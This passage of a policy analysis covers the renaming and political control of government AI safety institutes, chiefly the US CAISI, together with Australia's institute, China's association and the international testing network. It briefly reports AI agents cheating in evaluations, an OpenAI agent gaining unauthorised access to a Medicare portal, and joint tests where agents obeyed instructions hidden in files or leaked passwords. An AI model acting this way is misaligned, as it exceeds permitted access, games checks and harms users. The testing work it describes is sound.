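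Two reports support the view that little changed in June 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported the announcement and included a statement calling it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The statement credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. More than a year later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with CAISI who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, was still at CAISI as its head of AI safety.

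Others see a real change of priorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic" and described a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. CAISI's own account of itself supports her. In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center:

- spreading AI through the American economy
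- shaping conditions abroad so that people adopt American AI
- tracking the competition between the United States and China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Accidental harm to people from an American model doesn't fit easily under any of these. But a few lines on a slide are a poor guide to an agency's daily work, and CAISI kept studying problems that don't involve an enemy. Its research blog, for example, has an article on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. Such cheating is a fault in the agent or the test, so it is a safety problem in the nuclear sense.

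Both readings are partly right, since the staff, the taskforce and most of the tests survived the renaming, but the official reasons for the tests changed. An institute can work as before for a long time after its official reasons change, but the new reasons start to matter when somebody has to decide what to cut, what to publish and whom to tell. American officials made several such decisions in 2026, when CAISI had had its new name for most of a year.

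### Testing a rival's models

CAISI has put its new rationale into practice by testing Chinese models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, according to NIST's news list. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June.

The British institute examined the same two models as part of a comparison of open-weight and closed models. It wanted to know how long a dangerous ability stays limited to a few companies' models before anyone can download a model that has it. This question matters to every government, including China's, and depends little on the developer's nationality. CAISI, however, is instructed to assess "adversary" systems and to keep American standards dominant, so it has more reason to look for faults in Chinese models than in American ones.

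CAISI's results may still be correct. A security team paid to find holes often finds real ones, and a Chinese model may well have weaknesses that its users ought to know about. Outsiders can also repeat the tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download, if CAISI describes the tests in enough detail. But a buyer in Kenya or Brazil choosing between a Chinese and an American model needs results for both, from the same tests, published on the same terms. If a government publishes mainly the faults of its rival's products, foreign readers will reasonably treat even its accurate reports as advertising.

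### Four months of conflict over control

Much of what is known about CAISI in 2026 comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the evidence is much stronger for some events than for others.

| 2026 | Event | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| April | The director leaves after four days | Several press reports; unnamed officials for the motive |
| May | An announcement of agreements with three companies disappears | A visible change to the website; unnamed people for the White House's part in it |
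| June | Public reports on models stop | Unnamed people, with later questions from Congress |
| July | The next director resigns | Public confirmation |
| 29 September | Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" | The published order |
| By 12 October | CAISI becomes CAISSI | The center's web page and press reports |
| October | The White House plans to take in three senior officials | Unnamed officials |
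| November | Staff report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials |

The director who left in April was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. According to Transformer, the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. That explanation comes from anonymous sources. But four days is too short to judge a director's work, so officials must have objected to something they knew, or could have known, before he started.

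In May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The announcement later disappeared from the website without explanation. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from June, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that White House officials ordered the removal while finishing an executive order on AI. Removing the announcement didn't in itself cancel the agreements, and the companies may have kept working with CAISI as planned, but it is harder to hold the parties to agreements that the public can't see.

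Shortly afterwards, Trump signed the order, probably Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Stanciuc describes it as a slimmed-down order that asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review. About a week later, according to the Journal's sources, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. CAISI could still test models and advise other agencies. In the same week as the order, the White House published a national security memorandum whose section on AI threats named security officials but not CAISI.

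The Journal describes a struggle more between offices than between ideas. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Some other officials were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the industry.

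OpenAI took CAISI's side and asked the government to give it more money and responsibility. CAISI examines OpenAI's models, but it cannot stop a release and has known the leading developers for years. A group of national security officials, by contrast, might declare a model too risky and delay its release. OpenAI's support therefore reflects the quality of CAISI's staff, and probably also how little the company had to fear from them.

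Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed the administration, and one argument for the halt was that a detailed report on what the model can break into would also help attackers. But a government with this worry can publish a short version, or wait until companies have fixed the holes. The British institute published its finding that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses but left out how to do it. A ban on all assessments also covers the harmless ones, and a temporary ban with no end date tends to last.

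CAISI had little influence on the largest decisions of that period. Transformer reports that the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest between people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The Commerce Department formally decided to block the models, but its testers were only peripherally involved.

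The theory of securitization fits this case better than it fits either renaming. Officials presented a technology as a danger to the nation, and exceptional measures followed: controls on a domestic company's product, a halt to publication, and decisions by a small group. CAISI lost influence because other offices had a better claim to the subject, whereas the theory would predict a stronger role for a body with a national security mandate. If a civilian laboratory justifies its existence by national security, national security officials may want to do its work themselves.

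Fall resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST, became his temporary replacement (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the center still had no permanent director.

### "Super Intelligence"

The center's name changed again in the autumn because of a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, hours after a lunch with technology executives, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but it doesn't change statutes or require agencies to rewrite old regulations or contracts. Its official reason is that the old term no longer adequately describes what the technology can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*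 contains the full text.

The newspaper gives a more practical reason, that the president wanted to improve the technology's image. It cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that Trump posted on 8 October that the White House regarded anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". He mentioned no penalty, and the order contains none.

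Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The order gives "Super Intelligence" the definition that American law already has for AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. In federal correspondence, the term therefore now includes even a spam filter. The definition could change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new one for Congress to consider. Arnold & Porter point out that a broader or narrower definition could alter which products fall under existing laws, though the scope of those laws stays the same until Congress acts.

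NIST staff edited the agency's general page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the order. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* quotes a notice in which NIST promised to adopt the new term "as directed". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably between the order and 12 October, when press reports were already using the name. Simply replacing the term in the old name would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The new name instead keeps most of the old abbreviation and puts "innovation" before "standards".

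The mandate did not change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that it refers to NIST staff in two places where the statement referred to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports a similar change at the Pentagon, where the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took a new name, logo and web address, but its programmes and contracts would continue as before.

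We can learn almost nothing about the center from the second American renaming, but it may cause some trouble abroad. Mondaq's analysis warns that federal terminology could drift away from the terms in international standards and American state laws. An American official who works on a shared testing standard now has instructions to avoid the word that all his foreign colleagues use. The word is easy to translate, but if Congress adopts a new definition, the American and foreign terms might cover different sets of systems. Officials might then agree to rules without agreeing on what the rules cover.

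### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026, a Reuters report published by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a story from the news website The Information. A White House official had told the website that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce Department official added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the center jointly with him. That would have been in April, the month the White House removed Burns. The officials were anonymous, but they came from both the White House and the Commerce Department, which makes the story somewhat more credible.

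The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gave a similar account in November. Two former government officials said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They withheld their names to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The earlier account described a planned move and this one an informal line of reporting, but both may describe the same arrangement at different stages. Formally, CAISSI remains part of NIST, under the Commerce Department.

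Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects more broadly that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He points, among other things, to who sits on Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member.

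Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since Jade Leung's second job, as an adviser to the British prime minister, probably helped her institute get heard. A White House official gave The Information a similar reason for the American plan, saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions.

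The British institute, however, can publish what it finds, and its directors signed a public letter that was uncomfortable for their own government. If a minister ignored or softened their results, people could notice. CAISSI's staff have no permanent director to defend them and, since June, much less opportunity to publish, so they depend entirely on the goodwill of the officials they report to.

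### Ten million dollars a year

The center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop, so its regular budget stayed level from the Biden administration through the first renaming. By the measure Axios proposed in 2025, the administration neither punished the institute nor gave it priority. But AI models became far more capable in those years, and there were more of them to test, so the same budget paid for less oversight each year.

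Two press comparisons with the American center imply that the British institute's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year. The Associated Press reports a ratio of one to eight, counting only the $10 million that Congress provides to the center. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. Its funding comparison also includes half of a $10 million loan that the center is spending over two years, which brings the American total to about $15 million. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computer projects.

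The British institute has had more visible influence than CAISI on several recent American models. Transformer reviewed the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The count is a rough measure, because CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies or the government kept confidential.

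The center still exists at the commerce secretary's discretion, and no law requires a later secretary to keep it. Obernolte's bill H.R. 9363, apparently the one that Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the center by statute and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the center will need closer to $100 million, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported that sum. He offered an amendment to authorise that amount but withdrew it. According to FedScoop, he did so because nobody could yet know the right figure, but Transformer's sources say a procedural rule kept the committee from going above $20 million.

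Kratsios told the committee in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggles to hire people who could earn much more at AI companies, and he wanted to bring them in for limited periods. The bill would authorise money, but Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. A statute would help more with the other problem of 2026, because officials would find it harder to weaken a center whose duties were set by law. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of energy, war (the administration's name for the Defense Department) or state, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote business. A move to the Pentagon would settle the question that both renamings left open, and it would make the center a difficult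 partner for most foreign scientists.

### What it still publishes, and for whom

By mid-November, NIST's news list included CAISSI guidance on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during the training and testing of AI systems, so the Associated Press overstated the case when it reported that month that the center had "stopped publishing its research". The guidance is among the most useful things the center could have written, because it covers accidents as well as attacks and followed a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly gone out of control.

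The assessment of GLM-5.2 is also on the center's page. Z.ai released that model on 16 June, the same month as the halt, so CAISI must have finished the assessment around the time of the halt or later. If officials meant to stop all reports on models, they made an exception for a Chinese one. The security argument can explain this. An official might worry that a report on an American model's abilities would help America's enemies, but see no such risk in exposing the flaws of a model that is already free to download. The commercial argument explains it equally well. Either way, foreign readers can learn from CAISSI about the weaknesses of Chinese AI but not, for now, about those of the models that most of the world's companies buy. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, which suggests they were not getting the results either.

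Cooperation with Britain has continued at the working level. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and tests, and NIST's news list for 2026 includes a joint exercise by CAISI and the British institute. But in September, the office Cairncross leads asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models from the British. Cairncross also told CAISI to stop publishing, according to the Journal, and was one of the two officials to whom its senior staff were to report. The American and British testers may get on as well as before, but an office whose job is to keep secrets from attackers now decides what they may share.

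## Institutes elsewhere, and languages with one word for safety and security

So far only Britain and the United States seem to have removed "safety" from an institute's name. Japan and South Korea still used the word in 2026, and Australia chose it for a new institute nine months after Kyle's speech in Munich.

| | Name | Start | Home | Main work | "Safety" in the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
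| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Innovation Platform Agency, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | Evaluation methods, guides for companies | Kept |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Evaluation, research, help for companies | Kept, and used in a law |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Designated May 2024 | Existing government body | Research | Only in its designation as the country's AI safety institute |
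| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Funding announced April 2024 | Coalition of existing institutions | Evaluation | Yes, in 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act, evaluation | Never |
| France | AI Evaluation Center in 2024 | National network announced January 2025 | Several existing bodies | Evaluation, innovation | Not in 2024 |
| India | National counterpart to the safety institutes | Announced January 2025 | Several existing bodies | Little detail at the start | Unclear |
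| China | AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Eight institutions, with Tsinghua University as contact | Representing China abroad | Yes, beside "development" |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing, monitoring harms, advising regulators | Chosen after the British change |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. The entries for Singapore, Canada and the EU rely mostly on the 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues, and those for France and India largely on *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Any of these five names could have changed since, though a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) still calls Singapore's body "SG-AISI".

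Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024 (Japan AI Safety Institute, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, 2024), exactly a year before the British renaming. It has kept its name, though its secretariat has a security team and the twelve ministries and agencies that take part include the Ministry of Defense and the National Police Agency. Most of its publications give practical advice, for instance on red-teaming, data quality and how a company should set up a chief AI officer.

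The Korean institute would be harder to rename than the American center, which has no statute protecting its name. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* placed the Korean institute inside a state research institute. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, directs the science minister to establish, designate or operate an AI safety institute, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Article 12 is headed "AI Safety Institute" in the text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), so a new name would probably need an amendment.

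When the Korean institute opened, The Korea Times (2024) reported that it would study both the abuse of AI and the loss of control over it. Korea AISI's *Vision & Mission* adds "national security risk response", which it lists under support for Korean AI companies. *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* says the institute also hopes to make those companies more competitive and help them expand abroad. South Korea therefore put under "safety" both the security work that Britain highlighted in its institute's new name and the support for industry that the United States highlighted in its own.

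Keeping "safety" in its name, though, doesn't guarantee that an institute will address the possibility that advanced AI might be difficult to control. Singer and colleagues point out that neither France nor India mentioned this possibility when announcing their institutes in January 2025. The British institute continued to work on it after dropping "safety" from its name a few weeks later.

### Australia's new institute

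Australia chose the name after Britain and the United States had both renamed their institutes. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the announcement by Ayres and Charlton, mentions neither renaming. Briefings released under freedom of information, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), suggest two reasons for choosing the word "safety", neither of which depends on a view of the British renaming. Officials wrote that the announcement would reaffirm the commitments on AI safety that Australia had made at the summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The institute also belonged to the part of the government's national AI plan called "Keeping Australians Safe".

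Australia's AI Safety Institute tests frontier models and agents and monitors how AI affects families, communities and businesses, according to its *About us* page. It also supports the regulators responsible for privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. Through discrimination law, its work therefore includes bias, which the British government ruled out as a focus. The mandate also covers deliberate harm. Australia has joined tests of whether agents leak data or help with fraud, and Ayres, the industry minister, spoke of keeping people safe from "malign uses of AI". The British founding paper of 2023 used "safety" in roughly the same sense.

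The institute has four teams:

- The first tracks new risks and harms that have already occurred.
- The second tests advanced models and researches how they fail.
- The third advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence community.
- The fourth handles requests from the rest of government and follows whether the responsible agencies act on a risk.

This follow-up is useful because an institute without powers can easily publish a warning that nobody acts on. The third team's contacts and the institute's technical partnership with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency, look much like the British institute's links with the security services. Khlaaf's worry about evaluators who work closely with defence would apply to both countries, whatever their institutes are called.

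Australia's institute is also small. The government gave it A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, and made it a branch within a division of the department. With so little money and so many harms to monitor, it will probably rely heavily on tests done by others. The ministers had promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Three months later, officials described it as "not a compliance or enforcement body", with no statutory powers. The two statements are consistent if the institute only helps the regulators that enforce the law, but a reader of the first would have expected it to have a larger role.

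The government now plans to add the missing powers. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent searching for information on public health spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI said that the access was unintentional and that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

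According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters, the regulator would check developers' safety measures, evaluate models independently and impose heavy fines. Companies would have to report cyber incidents as well as cases in which an AI system doesn't behave as intended. The Medicare case was a security breach caused by a safety failure, since nobody had meant the agent to break in. A duty to report only attacks by hostile people might have missed it. Albanese's government hopes to put the rules before parliament in 2027, so they may still change.

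### The Chinese association

The China AI Safety and Development Association held its first public event in Paris on 11 February 2025, three days before the British renaming. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions: Tsinghua and Peking universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and five research bodies, some under government ministries. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, quotes the association's website as saying it represents "China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world".

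It is less clear whether the association speaks for the Chinese government. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find such claims credible but could not determine its exact relationship to the government. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, has spoken publicly about the association. It seems to have permission to represent China in discussions, but probably has no authority to commit the government or Chinese companies to anything. Foreign officials who agree on a test with it would still need to find out whether a ministry backs the agreement.

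In mid-2025 the association, unlike the British institute, did not test models itself, and it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. But three of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, have run evaluations on questions ranging from whether a model damages China's image to whether it helps users make dangerous chemicals. According to Singer and colleagues, the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

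The coalition also meant that the government didn't have to choose among the several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that seemed to be competing during 2024 to become China's institute. One of the eight members, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little record in AI safety. It supports industry associations and does work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to coordinate, or to speak for economic development against the members who worry about risk.

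Some of the people involved are very worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A document presented at the association's launch called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also called for countries to work together against the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime, with the United Nations at the centre and the safety institutes sharing their methods. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted to take part in global discussions, but it gave this role to scientists whose concerns are close to those of the first British institute.

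China now has a national body but has not joined the international network of institutes. DigiChina thought China was absent in 2024 at least partly because it lacked such a body, but the Japanese presentation of July 2026 still lists only the original ten members. The association remains active, and on 18 July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on evaluation and standards, recorded in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

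### What translation does to the names

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for safety and security. A seat belt is an *anquan* belt, and the UN Security Council is the *anquan* council. German uses *Sicherheit* for both, and everyday French uses *sécurité*. In a plain translation into any of these languages, the AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute can have the same name, which hides the British change. The American change is still visible because these words for safety don't also mean "standards and innovation".

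The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a post by an American advocacy group, goes further and describes English as one of the few languages that separate the two ideas. Many languages do use one everyday word for both, but specialists can separate the ideas when they need to. French nuclear engineers, for example, call safety *sûreté* and keep *sécurité* for protection against hostile acts. A translator of the British name could add a few words about attacks or misuse, though a journalist in a hurry probably won't. ČT24's report on the Australian regulator uses *bezpečnost*, which means both safety and security.

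The English version of the association's launch document switches terms within one paragraph, calling for better "AI safety" and then for "AI security research networks". The Chinese version uses *anquan* both times. An English reader might see two policies, or a shift towards defence, where the Chinese text only repeats a word.

A more serious misunderstanding can arise in the other direction, because for the Chinese government *anquan* also includes control over political content. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require *anquan* evaluations, which according to Singer and colleagues are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an AI *anquan* supervision system without specifying which risks it should cover. If a British and a Chinese delegation sign a text promising tests for "AI safety", the British delegation may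 expect tests for help with biological weapons, while the Chinese delegation may include tests for criticism of the party. They can avoid this by listing the tests in the text, although that takes more work than agreeing on a word.

The association's name also varies. The usual English version puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese version reverses them. Singer and colleagues think this is deliberate, meant to emphasize safety to foreigners and development at home. They may be right, but the English name was unsettled at the time. The Institute for AI International Governance used the Chinese order in its English headline, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), and Fu Ying called the body a "network" in the same week. Some of the difference may therefore just be poor coordination.

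### How foreigners reacted

Foreign governments seem to have said nothing in public about the British renaming itself. The Center for AI Policy, a private American group, criticised it on the day. The group feared that the institute would deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. That was a reasonable reading of the British press release, but the institute's later work did not confirm it. The group also advised American officials not to waste time on naming, and to make sure that their own institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults.

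The closest thing to an official reaction came in December 2025 and concerned the international network's new name. *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the change followed calls led by Britain. The head of the Korean institute explained it as a way to realign the network's priorities with rapid changes in AI. He had little reason to criticise a decision the members had just taken together, so his calm is only weak evidence of what he thought. But his institute kept "safety" in its own name, so he evidently didn't think the national bodies had to change theirs too.

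There is more evidence of difficulties over governments' conduct than over wording. Singer and colleagues expected the Chinese association to struggle to work with the United States because of hawkish attitudes in both countries, American doubts about technical cooperation, and uncertainty about CAISI's future. A bigger obstacle was the United States' decision to put one of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. Singapore, whose centre belongs to the same international network as CAISI, had worked with the academy on red-teaming.

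## The international network of institutes and the AI summits

The network to which both CAISI and Singapore's centre belong grew out of the AI Seoul Summit, where ten countries and the European Union announced on 21 May 2024 that they wanted to create "an international network among key partners" for the science of AI safety. According to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they wanted this cooperation to be based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". They considered sharing information on what models can do, monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents", and developing tests together. They also intended to use the International AI Safety Report, the review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, to guide and align their policies.

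Some institutes were already cooperating in pairs. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, mentions an April 2024 announcement that the EU's AI Office and the American institute would develop tools together. A network could spare each new institute from negotiating such an arrangement with all the others.

### Ten members, without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not get their own seats, and Kenya became a member without having signed it.

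In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes set out four areas of work: research, testing, shared guidance on matters such as interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members qualified their plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can keep its test results to itself without breaking a commitment.

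According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, governments and foundations also committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, which can aid fraud and the production of child sexual abuse material. The largest contribution for the year was $3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID for safe and responsible AI in its partner countries, including this research. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, but the total seems to include only the first year. The donors apparently meant to spend the money through their own programmes, which left the Network without a budget of its own.

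In its announcement, the American government did not explain China's absence. DigiChina's explanation was that China lacked a national body to send, but this fits less well now that the Chinese association exists. China's failure to sign the Seoul statement cannot be the reason either, since Kenya took part without having signed it.

The phrase "key partners" suggests that the founders meant to choose whom they worked with. The United States also used the San Francisco meeting to announce its TRAINS taskforce, which was meant to stop adversaries from misusing American innovation, and this would have been awkward with a Chinese delegation present. This evidence is circumstantial, and there is no public sign that China asked to join or that any member objected. Scientists from governments outside the Network attended the meeting, but the announcement doesn't name their countries.

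### Three joint tests

American, British and Singaporean staff led the first joint test, which the members finished in time for the launch. The members tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it made things up when answering from a given text. They learned mostly about testing itself, in particular that small differences in how two teams set up the same test could change the result. Governments that compare findings without comparing methods may therefore be misled.

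The members published the second test on 10 February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the test, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third test, the largest so far, examined agents. It was published on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), and a full report followed in January 2026.

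*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. They gave two models simulated tools, including one for reading files, so that a mistake could do no real damage. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent was supposed to ignore the instruction and complete the user's request.

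The last group of tasks involved no hostile person. For example, a user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked what to do. The members combined all these tasks into one test of "agent safety", although in the terms used in the nuclear field, the password is a safety problem and the fake passport and the hidden instruction are security problems.

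The agents did badly, passing about 40% of tasks in English according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one, compared with about 99% in an earlier joint test that used ordinary conversation. The two tests used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough. The pass rate reflects usefulness as well as safety. An agent could fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that it did harm.

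The members also used two further models to mark the agents' work and had people check the marks. The models' marks differed from the human markers' in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. This matters for small institutes, which would like to use models for marking because human markers are expensive.

In a separate part of the test, British, Australian and EU staff ran the same hacking exercises on two open-weight models with different settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process in one attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the answers made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may understate what the agents can do.

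One government would find it hard to run these tests alone. Members translated the tasks into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and provided fluent speakers to check the results. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks. Readers can learn from the third test how to test an agent, but they can't tell which agents to avoid because the members hid the models' names.

American staff helped to lead the first test but are not on the published participant lists for the second and third. The second came out three weeks after Trump returned to office and four days before the British renaming, so neither institute's change of name caused the Americans' absence from it. They still came to meetings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States among those represented in Vancouver in July 2025, a month after CAISI got its name. Kenya is the only member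 missing from that list.

### The new name

The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They confirmed that the Network would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took on the new role of Network Coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that a draft document described the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

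The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with the technology. That is a reason to do more work on measurement, but the members could have done it under the old name. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called trust "the foundation of progress", and the government said that public trust would help people adopt AI. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the old name.

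The Network's new description of its work, "Measurement, evaluation and science", uses scientific terms and mentions no threat or enemy. The Network did not follow the British institute in adopting the word "security", even though Britain became the Network's coordinator as part of the same changes. The members were therefore probably not trying to present AI as a threat to their nations.

One interpretation is that the members were retreating from safety. The old name committed them, at least in public, to asking whether AI might hurt people, while a network for measurement can spend its time on how well a model answers science questions. In *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the civil society project CADE described this as a change to the network's mandate as well as its name.

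The members may also have chosen the name to keep everyone in the Network. By December 2025 neither of the two oldest institutes called itself a safety institute, and CAISI was part of NIST, a measurement agency. American officials could defend the new name at home. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST attributes CAISI's membership to Lutnick's instructions and says that it serves to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name.

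There is no public evidence that Washington threatened to leave unless the name changed, so this second interpretation rests on how well the new name suited the Americans. The two interpretations could both be true, since the members could have kept the United States in the network by giving up the subjects it disliked. Their work since then should show whether they did.

### What the members have done since San Diego

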